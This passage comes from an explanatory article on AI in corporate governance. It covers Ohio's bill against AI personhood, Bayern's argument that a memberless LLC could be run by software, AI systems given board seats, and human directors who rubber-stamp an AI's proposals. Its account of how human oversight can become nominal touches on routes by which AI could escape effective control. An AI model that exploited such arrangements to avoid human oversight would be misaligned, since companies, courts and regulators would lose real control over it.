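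*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports that the bill's sponsor wants to stop people from using "the AI did it" as a legal defence. The technology industry group TechNet objects that product liability law already covers defective software and that new rules would only add lawsuits, while the Alliance for Secure AI says the bill closes a dangerous loophole. The liability rules would matter more than the ban on AI managers, because a company could get around the ban by appointing a person who does what the AI recommends, but that wouldn't remove its duty to pay for harm.

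A ban in one state might also have little effect on companies incorporated elsewhere. American courts normally use the law of the state where a company is incorporated to decide who may run it. An AI-managed company from Delaware might therefore be able to sell to customers in Ohio even if Ohio banned such companies, though Ohio's liability rules could still apply to any harm it did there.

### Companies with no human members

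The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that existing American law may already allow software to control a company with no people in it. The method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, which has members instead of shareholders and can write most of its own rules:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to doing whatever a certain piece of software decides.
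3. The person gives the LLC some money and leaves, so that it has no members.

Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain time, often 90 days. Bayern argues that in some states the operating agreement can override this. Where it can't, two LLCs might own each other, so that each has a member without needing a human one.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer and other critics reply that no legislature intended this and that courts would not read the statutes so literally. No court seems to have decided the question. Nay, who co-wrote a 2023 essay on it in the journal Science, also thinks that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI from running a company alone. Patibanda-Sanchez has been more cautious about Delaware. She said an AI probably could not even set up an LLC there because the process requires too many "human touches".

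The proposed AIC would not allow Bayern's arrangement, because an AIC would dissolve if it lost its owner, and one AIC could not own another. A company without members would also have trouble with banks, which want to know which people own and control their customers. Most owners who adopt AI managers will have no reason to leave anyway, because they will want to keep the profits.

### AI on the board

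Several companies have announced that an AI has joined their leadership. The titles are more impressive than the powers.

| AI system | Announced position | Actual power |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL, at the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures (2014) | Board member | Not a legal director, but the human directors agreed not to invest without its support |
| Tang Yu, at a subsidiary of the Chinese games company NetDragon (2022) | Rotating chief executive | Unclear; the parent company kept its human directors and executives |
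| Aiden Insight, at the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC (2024) | Board observer | Can analyse and advise, but has no vote |
| SKAI, at Kazakhstan's state investment fund Samruk-Kazyna (2025) | Voting board member | One vote, which the human members can outvote |

VITAL probably had the most influence over its company's decisions, because the directors' promise gave it something close to a veto. Yet it was a simple program by today's standards and had no legal position. SKAI has a vote, but the people on its board can overrule it. Hanneke Faber, the chief executive of Logitech, has called for AI agents in every board meeting. That would be a useful experiment, but an agent that takes notes and answers questions is only an adviser.

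### The human who always says yes

These examples show how far formal control, the legal right to decide, can differ from effective control, the ability to determine what happens. A company can satisfy Delaware's law with directors who approve everything an AI proposes. As far as its managers were concerned, the AI would run the company, but no register would show this.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an AI sends a director 400 proposals a day. Working eight hours, the director has 72 seconds for each. If the first thousand all turn out well, most people will spend less time on the next thousand. After a year, the director may no longer know enough about the business to recognise a bad proposal.

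In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on Uber's closure of drivers' accounts that software had flagged for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that in some of them the human involvement was little more than a "symbolic act", and treated those decisions as automated. UK company law has a related idea, the "shadow director", a person whose instructions the official directors usually follow. An AI can't be one, because it is not a person, but somebody who controlled the AI might be.

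A person with formal control but little effective control may end up mainly as the one to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A company might find it convenient to pay someone to fill that role. But the risk of liability might also make that person take the job seriously, as the law intends.

A director who approves nearly all of an AI's proposals may still be in control, since a good AI would make proposals that deserve approval. A company could test this by occasionally slipping in a deliberately bad proposal and checking whether the director rejects it. It would also help to know how often directors change proposals, how long they spend on each one, and whether the company could still operate if they said no. Delaware's trial would collect some of the records needed to study this, because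 AICs would have to document every action. But the draft bill would exempt many of the records given to regulators from the state's freedom of information law, so outsiders might not see them.
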